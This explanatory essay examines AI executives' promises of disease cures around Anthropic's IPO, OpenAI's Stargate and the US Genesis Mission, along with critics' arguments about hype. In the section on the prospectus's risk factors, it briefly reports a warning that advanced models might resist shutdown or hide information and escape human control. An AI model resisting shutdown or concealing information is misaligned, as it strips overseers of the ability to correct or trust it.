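| August | Amodei's post on X | "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease" | About 5 to 10 years | He admits it may sound crazy, even to biologists |
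| 26 October | Prospectus | AI could "profoundly accelerate" progress in medicine, "potentially curing" several major diseases | None given | "Potentially" |
| 10 November | Roadshow video | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past" | Less than a decade | "I think" |
| 19 November | Amodei's message on the first day of trading | AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade" | A decade | The AI must be "sufficiently powerful" and work with people; results are early and trials take time |

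The passage in the prospectus gives no date or speed-up factor, so it can't ever be proved wrong. The roadshow forecast has a deadline of November 2036, and it goes further than the August post. Hepatitis C, for example, is now "possible to cure", but it is not a relic of the past because millions of people still have it. Amodei was therefore promising investors that scientists would discover treatments and that those treatments would reach patients.

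The lists of diseases differ too. The prospectus lists cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. In the video, Amodei left out the genetic and infectious diseases and added mental illness, which his 2024 essay had also included.

In that essay, he had counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, but in the roadshow sentence he counted from the day he was speaking. For the forecast to come true, powerful AI would have to arrive by late 2031 if the work takes five years, and would already have to exist if it takes ten. Elsewhere in the video, Amodei said people could create "an age of miracles" if "we do this right", but he did not attach that condition to the forecast about diseases.

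He restored the starting condition on 19 November, when he wrote of "sufficiently powerful AI". Anthropic had set the share price the day before, so investors in the offering had already bought their shares. The forecast was bold in August, cautious in October, bold again on 10 November and cautious again on 19 November, so it did not grow steadily bolder as the sale approached.

### Liability for what a company tells investors

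The law probably explains some of the prospectus's caution. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement is false or misleading about an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable, unless they show that they checked the document with reasonable care. The company, its directors and the banks therefore all have a reason to leave out a date that nobody can support.

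American securities rules treat a recorded roadshow as a written offer separate from the registration statement, and buyers can sue over misleading statements in either. If they sue over the roadshow, the company can defend itself by showing that it did not know the statement was misleading and could not reasonably have found out, a defence it lacks for the registration statement.

In either place, a forecast is harder to sue over than a sales figure. An honest opinion about the future is not a lie if it turns out to be wrong, and "I think" helps mark the roadshow remark as an opinion. Financial Express reported that the forecast was Amodei's personal estimate and that no medical study or clinical trial supported it.

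The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains that until a registration statement takes effect, the company cannot sell the shares or accept offers for them, and its publicity is restricted. Amodei published his August post and his September post about cures after Anthropic had submitted its draft. A company can keep talking about its research while it prepares an offering, so the timing does not make the posts part of the sale, but potential buyers could read them.

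The difference in liability therefore explains only part of the contrast. Anthropic could have used the prospectus's wording in the video, and it did not have to give investors a date.

### Criticism of the roadshow

The psychologist Gary Marcus replied within two days in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), calling the claim about mental illness "absolute fantasy" and writing that the video's promises would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush. Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos, and a jury convicted her of defrauding its investors. Marcus was not a neutral reader, since he had just published an essay on why he wouldn't buy Anthropic's shares.

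Several other people made the same comparison. The journalist Charlotte Alter asked how Amodei's claim that AI can cure cancer differed from Holmes's claim that Theranos could test blood, when both used "can" to mean that something might one day be possible. But Holmes falsely told investors that Theranos's machines already worked. Amodei was talking about the future, and his listeners knew that nobody had cured Alzheimer's. The comparison would fit better if Anthropic had misdescribed what Claude could already do.

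Kalinic quotes the biotech executive Rami Elghandour as saying that "these are insane things to say in an IPO pitch". Elghandour was objecting to the setting, so his criticism applies whether or not the forecast is fraudulent. Drug companies have to report trial results before investors believe in a single cure, but Amodei promised four groups of cures without naming a drug.

Some of the anger was at a version of his claim that left out "I think". The clip spread on X under a caption saying the diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years", and that post had 2.45 million views when Marcus reproduced it. Kalinic's article also omits "I think" from its quotation. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is very optimistic about AI in health care, would have objected even with those words included. He wished the forecast would come true but called it impossible.

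Critics had made similar complaints in September, when Amodei linked Claude's discovery of an enzyme system to cures for most diseases. Salon's *AI hype promises miracles. That's as risky as doomsday talk* (2026) reports that about 950 AI agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours before one found the pattern. Dimitri Perrin, of the Queensland University of Technology, said that the system resembled CRISPR in structure but that there was no evidence it worked like CRISPR. The search showed that AI could speed up one step of research, but it gave little indication of how soon patients would benefit, because nobody yet knew what the enzymes did.

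Salon also objected to hearing about miracle cures only weeks after warnings that AI might kill everyone, and called the choice between the two a false dichotomy. In a post that Marcus reproduces, the philosopher Megan Fritts compared Amodei and other heads of AI companies to cult leaders who offer doomsday and miraculous healing at once. Anthropic did present both to investors in its prospectus, though in much drier language.

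### Danger in the prospectus

Reuters saw a confidential draft of about 300 pages in late September. Risk factors took up nearly a third of it, more than twice the space given to describing the business, according to the Reuters analysis in the Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. The share was slightly lower in the public version. Risk factors filled over 90 pages (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*) of a 335-page document (KSL), or about 27 percent. By word count, they made up about 29 percent, based on 69,800 words in the risk section (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*) and 240,000 in total (newmoney, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*).

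Every such filing lists risks, partly because a company that has disclosed a problem is harder to sue over it, so the length of Anthropic's list does not by itself show that the company was using danger as a selling point. Many of the risks are ordinary business ones. For example, Anthropic could lose access to the computing power it rents. Sales through large technology companies brought in 47 percent of its revenue in 2025, and those companies also compete with it. Chakravorti complains that the filing says little about the risks to people who aren't investors, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public.

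Other passages would be unusual in most companies' filings. In the draft, Anthropic warned that advanced models might "resist shutdown" or hide information, and that AI could concentrate wealth and power enough to destabilise the world order. The public version mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Mint quotes a warning that AI could develop beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control".

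Newspapers focused most on the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests in filing* quotes a passage in which the company describes public narratives about AI, including the narrative that AI may pose such risks, though Hindustan Times reports the phrase as Anthropic's own warning. A company can list such a narrative as a business risk whether or not it is true, because frightened customers and politicians could hurt its sales.

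Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the public filing that Anthropic played down the danger. He finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats AI alignment mostly as routine engineering. He writes that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He and the reporters disagree partly because they compare the filing with other companies' prospectuses, which makes it look alarming, while he compares it with "The Adolescence of Technology", which makes it look mild.

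Anthropic does present its ability to handle AI's dangers as a selling point. Hindustan Times says the filing suggests that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the risks of AI. According to newmoney, the founders present devotion to the company's mission as a major competitive advantage that attracts talented staff. Financial Express reports that Amodei made the commercial argument himself in the roadshow video, saying that the company that "gets the risks right" would also have the "license to operate" because society would trust it.

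On this argument, a more dangerous technology makes a trusted company more valuable, as long as governments and customers can tell which companies deserve their trust. If they can't, an accident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them, and Anthropic's shareholders would lose money however careful Anthropic had been. The investor Byron Deeter, whose firm owns part of Anthropic, spoke favourably of the warnings, praising the "unique set of disclosures" and saying that the company was addressing problems much earlier than others had in the past.

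The prospectus fits less easily with Amodei's September call to slow down. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators regardless, but it would slow down only if the whole industry did. On the first day of trading, Amodei made what sounds like a broader promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that Anthropic would pace its own training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

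The founders can keep that promise even if shareholders object, because they hold a special class of share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Anthropic had also committed to about $901 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $71 billion due within a year. Payments that large make it hard for the company to wait, regardless of who controls the votes.

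### What investors paid, and what medicine might earn

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, which raised $81.3 billion and made this the largest IPO on record. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, even though technology stocks had been falling. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion, and its seven co-founders sold 23.65 million of their own shares for almost $2 billion. Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

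The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, put the company's value that day at around $2 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.8 trillion.

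These figures don't show how much the promise of cures added to the price. Anthropic's rapid growth gave investors a more obvious reason to buy. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, and much of the growth came from Claude Code, its tool for programmers. By the end of October, revenue was running at $81 billion a year. The offer price valued the company at 18 to 19 times that rate, so buyers were counting on much more growth, but it did not have to come from medicine.

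Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research company Morningstar, told CBS News that Anthropic "hasn't figured out yet" how to make life sciences lucrative. He ranked coding as the best-proven use of the company's AI, followed by cybersecurity and then financial and legal research. But he thought shortening any part of drug development would be worth a lot. He said a company such as Eli Lilly might pay hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to make an arthritis drug 2 percent better.

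Anthropic could therefore earn money from medicine without curing anything. One contract worth a billion dollars a year would add a little over 1 percent to its revenue. It could also find cures that would earn very little. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* reports that the company intended to do early research in areas that drug makers found financially unattractive, and wanted to find treatments for rare diseases. An investor who fully believed the roadshow forecast would still have needed a separate reason to expect the profits to go to Anthropic rather than to the drug companies using its models.

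Anthropic's own drug research was also very new. In September, a company spokesperson said its biology laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. In October, the month it filed the prospectus, the company wrote that it had "begun drug discovery efforts of our own". If these efforts take 12 years, the average according to Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, their first drug will reach patients in 2038, two years after the roadshow deadline.

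Medicine can also help the company's reputation. In August, Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) quoted Lloyd Price, who advises on digital health mergers and called the move into life sciences "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". He thought it gave AI companies a second source of income and a better public image before they sold shares. Khan likewise expected a company that helped cure a long-standing illness to gain much more trust.

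### Evidence about sincerity

Amodei published the forecast in an essay in October 2024, so he did not invent it for the 2026 share offering. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, citing a report in Quartz, noted at the time that the essay appeared while the company was reportedly trying to raise billions more from investors. The early date therefore does not rule out that he made the forecast to attract investors. However, AI companies raise money so often that almost any forecast by the head of one will come shortly before a request for funds.

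Adding the 5 to 10 years from his 2024 essay to his June estimate for powerful AI puts the cures between mid-2032 and mid-2038. About three quarters of that period falls before November 2036, so the roadshow remark, "less than a decade", is close to what he would say if he sincerely believed both forecasts. It is a simpler and somewhat more optimistic version of them.

His roadshow statement fits less well with the slowdown he wanted, which it did not allow for. If companies had taken the extra year or two he asked for in September, the same calculation would give a date between mid-2033 and mid-2040, and only about half of that period falls before the deadline.

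Anthropic's spending also doesn't settle whether the company believes in its medical plans. It built a laboratory and, according to media reports, paid about $400 million in stock for the biotech company Coefficient Bio. Those are expensive steps for a company that doesn't believe in its plans, but they could also be a way to improve its image or win drug makers as customers. The company said it would use the money from the offering for general purposes, including computing and hiring. People who expect AI to do the research would count the computing as spending on cures, but sceptics would not.

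Amodei's public statements are weaker evidence of insincerity than a private forecast with later dates, or a research budget based on much slower progress, would be. They are more useful for judging how careful he was. He had written in August that most people found talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, so he knew how such a promise would sound, but in November he still gave investors the version with the fewest conditions.

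## Stargate, Isomorphic Labs and the charge of investor hype

Like Anthropic, other AI companies have promised cures while raising huge sums. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, and told reporters that AI would cure diseases. Critics say AI companies make such promises mainly to keep money coming in.

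### Cancer vaccines at a data-centre launch

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that would invest the money over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Nolan's *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* (2025) names the first shareholders as OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. OpenAI's written announcement promises American leadership in AI, stronger national security and hundreds of thousands of jobs, but does not mention medicine.

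In the speeches, Altman said that diseases "will be cured at an unprecedented rate", according to The Daily Beast. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI deal fueling early cancer detection* (2025), Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, describes AI that finds early cancers in a blood test. Doctors would then sequence the tumour's genes, and AI and robots would make a vaccine for that patient "in about 48 hours".

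Neither man gave a date. Ellison's 48 hours also covers only making the vaccine, not the trials to show that it works. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI made big claims about transforming healthcare* (2025), Noémie Elhadad, who heads biomedical informatics at Columbia University's medical school, said that even with a 48-hour vaccine, clinicians might not know how to use it. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard asked who would pay for AI in hospitals. Both still saw reasons for hope in an investment of this size.

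Oracle's shares rose 7 percent that day, but investors could buy them without believing in the cancer vaccine, because Oracle could make money from data centres even if they never helped produce one. The launch also had a political audience. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) notes that OpenAI took full advantage of the publicity around the new administration. Trump in turn offered to use emergency declarations to get AI infrastructure built.

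### What the money has built

The first Stargate site, at Abilene in Texas, was already under construction when speakers at the White House launch mentioned a vaccine. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a gas power plant there five months before the launch. The speeches therefore can't explain the decision to build at Abilene, although they may have helped to raise money for later sites.

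Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that by 1 November 2026 the Abilene site had 824 megawatts of power for its computers and had cost $31.2 billion. That cost is about 6 percent of the $500 billion promised over four years, and more than two fifths of that time had passed. Total spending is higher, because other sites are under construction. At the site in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI found no working capacity in April and projected 2 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that by November construction there was well under way and the developers had a permit for 620 gas engines.

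OpenAI has also moved from building data centres to renting them. Diario Las Américas' *De constructor a inquilino* (2026), an opinion article that relies on reports by Bloomberg and The Information, says the joint company never hired staff. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

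Diario Las Américas adds that OpenAI cut its spending plans by more than half in three months, from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion. But the first figure covered eight years, and the second ran only to 2030. Planned annual spending fell by about a third, from $175 billion to roughly $120 billion.

Stargate has therefore produced working data centres but not the cures. Cleanview says OpenAI's competitors have built data centres faster and for less money.

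### Altman's decade of research in a month

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote about doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which would be a speed-up of 10 or 120 times. The singularity of the title is an imagined future in which technology outruns human abilities. Fortune (2026) credits Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book with helping to popularise the term.

Altman's sentence is conditional, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast. It concludes only that if the condition were met, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different", which is true by definition. The surrounding sentences are about using AI to find better algorithms and computer hardware, so the research he had in mind was AI research. Quoting him as predicting a decade of medical research in a month changes the field and drops the condition. However, Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts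 superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (2024) reports an earlier, broader prediction by Altman that each year would become as revolutionary as a decade.

Some of the essay's other forecasts can be proved wrong. Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring AI systems that can produce novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The first forecast has come true at least in mathematics. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, and then published solutions to more than 300 other problems in a day.

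Altman also promised "intelligence too cheap to meter", borrowing Lewis Strauss's phrase about electricity. He reasoned that once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. It is now much higher. If Abilene's equipment lasts five years, its capital cost is about $6.2 billion a year. Powering 824 megawatts of computers continuously costs about $430 million a year at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Free electricity would cut the combined bill by only about 6 percent. Altman's forecast depends on making chips and buildings far cheaper, just as cheap nuclear power depended on cheaper power stations.

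Altman's essay seems to address a worried public more than investors. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a post in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and the essay an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears AI much more, also says in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is trying to convince people that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be.

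In September 2025, Altman wrote that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". The Independent noted that OpenAI had announced an infrastructure deal with the chip maker Nvidia the day before. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion. Because Altman wrote "maybe", his statement would not be false if OpenAI spent that much and cancer remained uncured.

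### Isomorphic Labs and Sakana AI

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Demis Hassabis founded as an offshoot of Google DeepMind, is easier to check. An Economist article, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, reports that the company has 17 candidate molecules in development and is working on cancers, heart disease and immune conditions. If the work succeeds, Isomorphic will begin to earn a return as drug companies turn those molecules into medicines.

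Late in 2026, Isomorphic was still working towards the first human trial that Hassabis had promised by the end of the year. If all 17 molecules reach trials and succeed as often as other drugs do, one or two will become medicines. That could make Isomorphic a good investment, but it would be a very small part of curing all disease, which Hassabis has said may be possible within a decade or so.

In 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo research group, unveiled an "AI scientist" that it said could do every task involved in writing a scientific paper. In March 2026 it reported in *Nature* that one of the system's papers had passed the first round of review for a leading AI conference. More than two thirds of the papers written by people also passed that round. The result is evidence that AI can write an acceptable paper, but not much evidence that it can make an important discovery.

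### The critics' case

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that hype spreads because it serves entrepreneurs with products to sell, researchers with departments to fund, and "zealots" who benefit from the fiction (quoted in LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, 2026). Belsunces Gonçalves reports that the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has called artificial general intelligence "purely a marketing term". The institute also says that such AI has no clear path to profit.

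On this account, a promise works best when it is large and distant. If a cure for cancer were worth $50 trillion, a 1 percent chance of finding it would be worth $500 billion, the whole cost of Stargate. If the promise has no date, nobody can show that the chance is lower, and investors can keep investing. The same reasoning excuses present harms, because pollution from 620 gas engines seems minor compared with a cure for cancer. Belsunces Gonçalves cites other researchers who say that hype hides AI's harm to the environment and workers and draws scientists away from better questions.

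Belsunces Gonçalves adds that companies describe general AI as close when they want investment and as distant when someone might hold them to account. He says their timelines often follow funding cycles. He also mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a definition under which OpenAI would achieve general AI by generating at least $100 billion in profits. The public would be unlikely to infer this definition from OpenAI's promise that general AI will benefit "all of humanity".

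LaCroix and colleagues call a related practice "glosslighting", which means using a word with a narrow technical sense to suggest its richer everyday one. A company can advertise an "agent" and let customers imagine something that makes its own decisions. If anyone objects, the company can reply that it meant a program that calls a language model in a loop. The habit goes back at least to the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy chose in 1955 partly to attract funding, according to LaCroix and colleagues.

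LaCroix and colleagues do not discuss promises of cures, but their argument applies to some of the words in them. "Research" in Altman's essay means work on AI, but many readers will think of medicine. A chemist may use "cure" to mean a promising molecule, while other people may take it to mean a recovered patient. The paper stresses that nobody has to intend to deceive. Ambiguous words attract money and attention, so they spread even among people who sincerely mean one of the senses.

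Stargate only partly fits this account. The promises of cures had no dates, but the written announcement justified the spending with jobs and national security. Belsunces Gonçalves himself says Stargate's backers justified it by the need to compete in an AI race. People can count jobs and data centres within a few years, so the main public case for the money did not rely on distant benefits.

### Other reasons to promise cures

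Executives might also promise cures because they believe in them, because they want to hire scientists, or because they need the public to tolerate their data centres. The Economist suggests that AI companies may also do science because it improves their models.

| Explanation | When companies would make the promise | Who else would make it | What companies would spend money on |
|---|---|---|---|
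| Investor hype | Around funding rounds and large deals | Mainly people who profit from it or repeat those who do | Whatever raises the company's value |
| Sincere belief | At any time, even when it is unpopular | Some people with nothing to gain | Laboratories and trials as well as computers |
| Recruitment | When scientists are hard to hire | Other employers of scientists | Research that scientists admire |
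| Public legitimacy | When public opinion turns against AI | Politicians who support the industry | Benefits that voters can see |
| Better models | At no particular time | Nobody in particular | Problems with answers a computer can check |

The timing gives the hype explanation some support. If OpenAI announced ten large deals a year, a post on a random day would have about a 1 in 18 chance of falling on the day of a deal or the day after. But an executive who sincerely thinks that data centres will help cure cancer would also say so just after ordering some. The Independent may also have noticed this post because it came so soon after the deal, while posts at quieter times attracted less attention.

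Altman's remarks in August 2026, the month OpenAI leased the 10-gigawatt campus, fit the hype explanation less well. He mocked people in AI who offer the world a cure for all disease in exchange for power over its future, calling this "a terrible sales pitch". The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* accuses him of a U-turn, since he had made similar promises himself. But he was objecting mainly to the bargain, and did not say that AI would fail to find cures. A search for public approval better explains his change of tone, because by then even Amodei was saying that most people found talk of curing cancer deceptive. In November, Hale's *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (2026) reported another attempt to win people over.

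People with no AI company to promote have made similar claims. In 1962, long before there was an AI industry to invest in, I. J. Good forecast monthly "giant strides" in medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work for a research organisation, use the claim mainly as a warning. The claim therefore does not depend on investors, although today's authors may have heard some of it from the industry.

Forecasters outside the industry have sometimes allowed much more time for the cures. In Biohub's *Building Tools to Accelerate Science with Medscape’s Dr. Eric Topol*, the cardiologist Eric Topol recalls reading in The Economist in 1994 that all serious diseases would be cured by 2050. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a charity, set itself the goal of helping to cure, prevent or manage all disease by the end of this century. Both comparisons are imperfect, because The Economist's forecast came before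 modern AI and the charity's co-founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also runs Meta, which develops AI. But they suggest that a financial stake may affect the date people give more than whether they believe in cures.

Spending is harder to interpret. Stargate's money goes on chips and power, which make OpenAI's business more valuable, but someone who thought computing power was the main obstacle to a cure would also buy them. Isomorphic's 17 molecules and Anthropic's laboratory are better evidence of belief, because those companies are paying for some of the slow work that computers cannot do. Altman has also backed a longevity company outside OpenAI that was seeking $1 billion. Its chief executive told reporters it would have its first drug out "in the 2020s", according to Fortune (2025). Altman's backing is consistent with sincere belief, but he would also profit if the company succeeded.

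The Economist asks why AI companies do scientific research themselves, when they sell software to accountants without opening accountancy firms. Its answer is that models have become too good for ordinary tests and need harder problems. In a common training method, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each correct answer. Unsolved mathematics suits this method because a computer can check a formal proof even if it is new. Some people suspect that OpenAI's mathematics papers were a by-product of such training.

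This would help explain why OpenAI put so much work into mathematics, where answers are easy to check but patients gain little directly. The approach works only if skill in one science carries over to other tasks. In preliminary research, Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on questions about protein folding, and it also got better at other kinds of reasoning. The Economist's explanation accounts for the research, but it doesn't explain why companies promise that AI will cure cancer, since they could train their models on proofs without saying so.

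Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gives a simpler reason. "We just genuinely care about this endeavour", he told The Economist, adding that many of his colleagues had been scientists and still longed to make discoveries. His remark is evidence of a recruitment motive as much as of sincerity, since a company that employs such people needs to offer them science to do. The motives can easily coexist, and LaCroix and colleagues' version of the hype argument does not require anyone to be insincere.

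### Motive and truth

An executive's financial motive can make a promise of cures worthless as evidence, but it does not make the cures less likely. If the executive would make the promise whether or not the cures were likely, someone who thought the chance was 20 percent before hearing it should still think so afterwards. If executives instead make the promise in 90 percent of cases where it is true and 60 percent of cases where it is false, hearing it should raise that estimate to about 27 percent.

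The critics' argument is therefore most useful to people deciding how much to trust an executive's word. To judge whether Ellison's vaccine is possible, they would need to know how accurately AI can read a tumour's genes, whether the resulting vaccine keeps patients free of cancer, and how long a trial would take to show it, none of which they can learn from Oracle's share price.

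## The Genesis Mission and other government science programmes

The United States government has also claimed that AI will compress scientific progress, though by much less than the companies claim. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to build AI into publicly funded research. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Unlike the companies, the department has no shares to sell, but it needs money from Congress and computing power from some of those companies.

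### What the order requires

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Secretary of Energy to connect government supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories into a single platform. AI agents could then propose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose the next one. The Department of Energy can draw on 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies.

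| Deadline | What the Secretary of Energy has to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February (90 days) | List the computing power available |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review laboratories where AI could direct robotic experiments |
| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
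| 24 November (one year) | Send the president the first yearly report |

The goal of doubling comes from a Department of Energy press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), which promises to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promises only to "dramatically expand" the productivity of federal research. The order, issued the same day as both documents, does not mention doubling and commits no money.

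These are different goals, because the federal government pays for only part of American research. In Scientific American's interview *Darío Gil*, the official who leads the mission says that the country invests a trillion dollars a year in research and development and that the private sector carries out two thirds of it. If the mission improved only the remaining third, that third would have to become four times as productive to double the total.

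By July 2026 the wording had changed, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gave the aim as doubling "America's R&D output". Productivity is output for a given amount of money or work, so a government could double output by doubling its spending, without making research more productive.

### Fourteen years of research in ten

Suppose that the country spends the same amount on research every year, and that productivity rises by a constant percentage until it has doubled after ten years. That takes growth of 7.2 percent a year. After t years, productivity is 2^(t/10) times its starting level, and adding up the output of the whole decade gives:

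total output = ∫ 2^(t/10) dt, from t = 0 to t = 10, = 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4

The country would get 14.4 years' worth of research, at the starting rate, in ten years. The table compares this with other paths.

| Path over ten years | Productivity at the end, compared with the start | Years of output at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 10 |
| Steady growth to double | 2 | 14.4 |
| Doubling on the first day | 2 | 20 |
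| Steady growth that yields 50 years | 14 | 50 |
| Steady growth that yields 100 years | 37 | 100 |

In a 2024 essay, Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. The official goal adds about 4.4 years of research to the decade, while his forecast adds at least 40. The department could also meet its goal with much less than 14.4 years of output. If productivity stayed flat until 2034 and doubled in the last year, the goal would be met, but the decade would produce little more than ten years of research.

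Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress was already doubling every decade. By his account, the doubling that the Genesis Mission aims for would happen without it.

The official goal is bolder than Amodei's forecast in that its deadline doesn't depend on whether or when powerful AI arrives. Amodei counts his years from that arrival, whereas the department's decade runs from November 2025 to November 2035. The goal also covers all of American science and engineering, including fields where experiments are slow.

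The gap in size reflects different ideas of what AI will do. Amodei describes AI that does nearly everything a biologist does. Gil compares AI to the telescope and the microscope, and in the same interview advises young scientists to ignore "AI luminaries" who predict that their expertise will become obsolete. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website describes the programme as "AI for discovery, not automation", although the executive order refers to automating research workflows.

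Gil has also used far larger numbers. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he told a House committee that AI models can run 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. He said that if an adversary adopted such methods first, "They'll be 1,000x better". But by Amdahl's law, faster calculations could make a whole research programme 1,000 times faster only if the rest of the work took less than a thousandth of the original time.

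The doubling goal is much easier to reconcile with those figures. If half of the work in a typical project becomes 100 times faster, the whole project goes 1.98 times as fast. The mission's target for the electricity grid shows a similar gap between the speed of a task and its benefit. The department wants grid decisions to be 20 to 100 times faster, and expects at least a 10 percent improvement in cost and reliability.

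### The basis for the figure

The White House said that scientific progress had stalled despite soaring budgets, with fewer new drug approvals and more researchers needed for the same results. It expected AI to help by designing experiments and predicting the structures of proteins and materials, so that research that once took years could take "weeks or months".

A slowdown in research is a reason to want faster research, but it isn't evidence that AI can deliver it. It also makes the target of doubling research productivity harder to reach. If productivity would otherwise fall by 3 percent a year, it would be at 74 percent of its starting level after ten years, and AI would have to multiply it by 2.7 to reach double the starting level.

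Gil also points to AlphaFold, which he says turned about 200,000 known protein structures into more than 200 million in a few years. But AlphaFold was trained on decades of consistent data, and Gil told the House committee that the department would have to prepare datasets for other sciences "discipline by discipline and field by field".

None of these arguments leads to a factor of two rather than 1.2 or five. Officials seem to have chosen the figure as a target.

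### How anyone would know

To show that productivity had doubled, the department would need a measure of research output, a 2025 baseline for that measure, and the cost of producing the output. At the December 2025 hearing, Gil proposed to judge the mission by its computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models, and whether scientists used them. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reported at the time that officials were still working out how to measure success.

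Gil's measures track the tools rather than the science done with them. The department could buy twice as many computers and persuade every scientist to use them without producing a single extra discovery. The yearly report comes closer to measuring scientific progress, because it must cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". But AI can make papers much quicker to write, so the number of publications might double without any increase in important findings.

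The goal was no easier to check a year later. At a conference in November 2026, Gil and two laboratory directors avoided defining success by any single outcome, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Gil said he wanted scientists to have enough computing power to be limited only by their imagination and ability.

Some of the individual challenges have much clearer targets. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by IFP, a think tank that supports the programme, lists several. The department wants to build nuclear reactors at least twice as fast, cut their operating costs by more than half, halve the time spent on planning and paperwork at hazardous nuclear sites, and respond to nuclear threats in hours instead of days. Auditors could check all of these targets. But even meeting every one would not show whether American science had become twice as productive, because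 the results can't be added up into a single measure of productivity.

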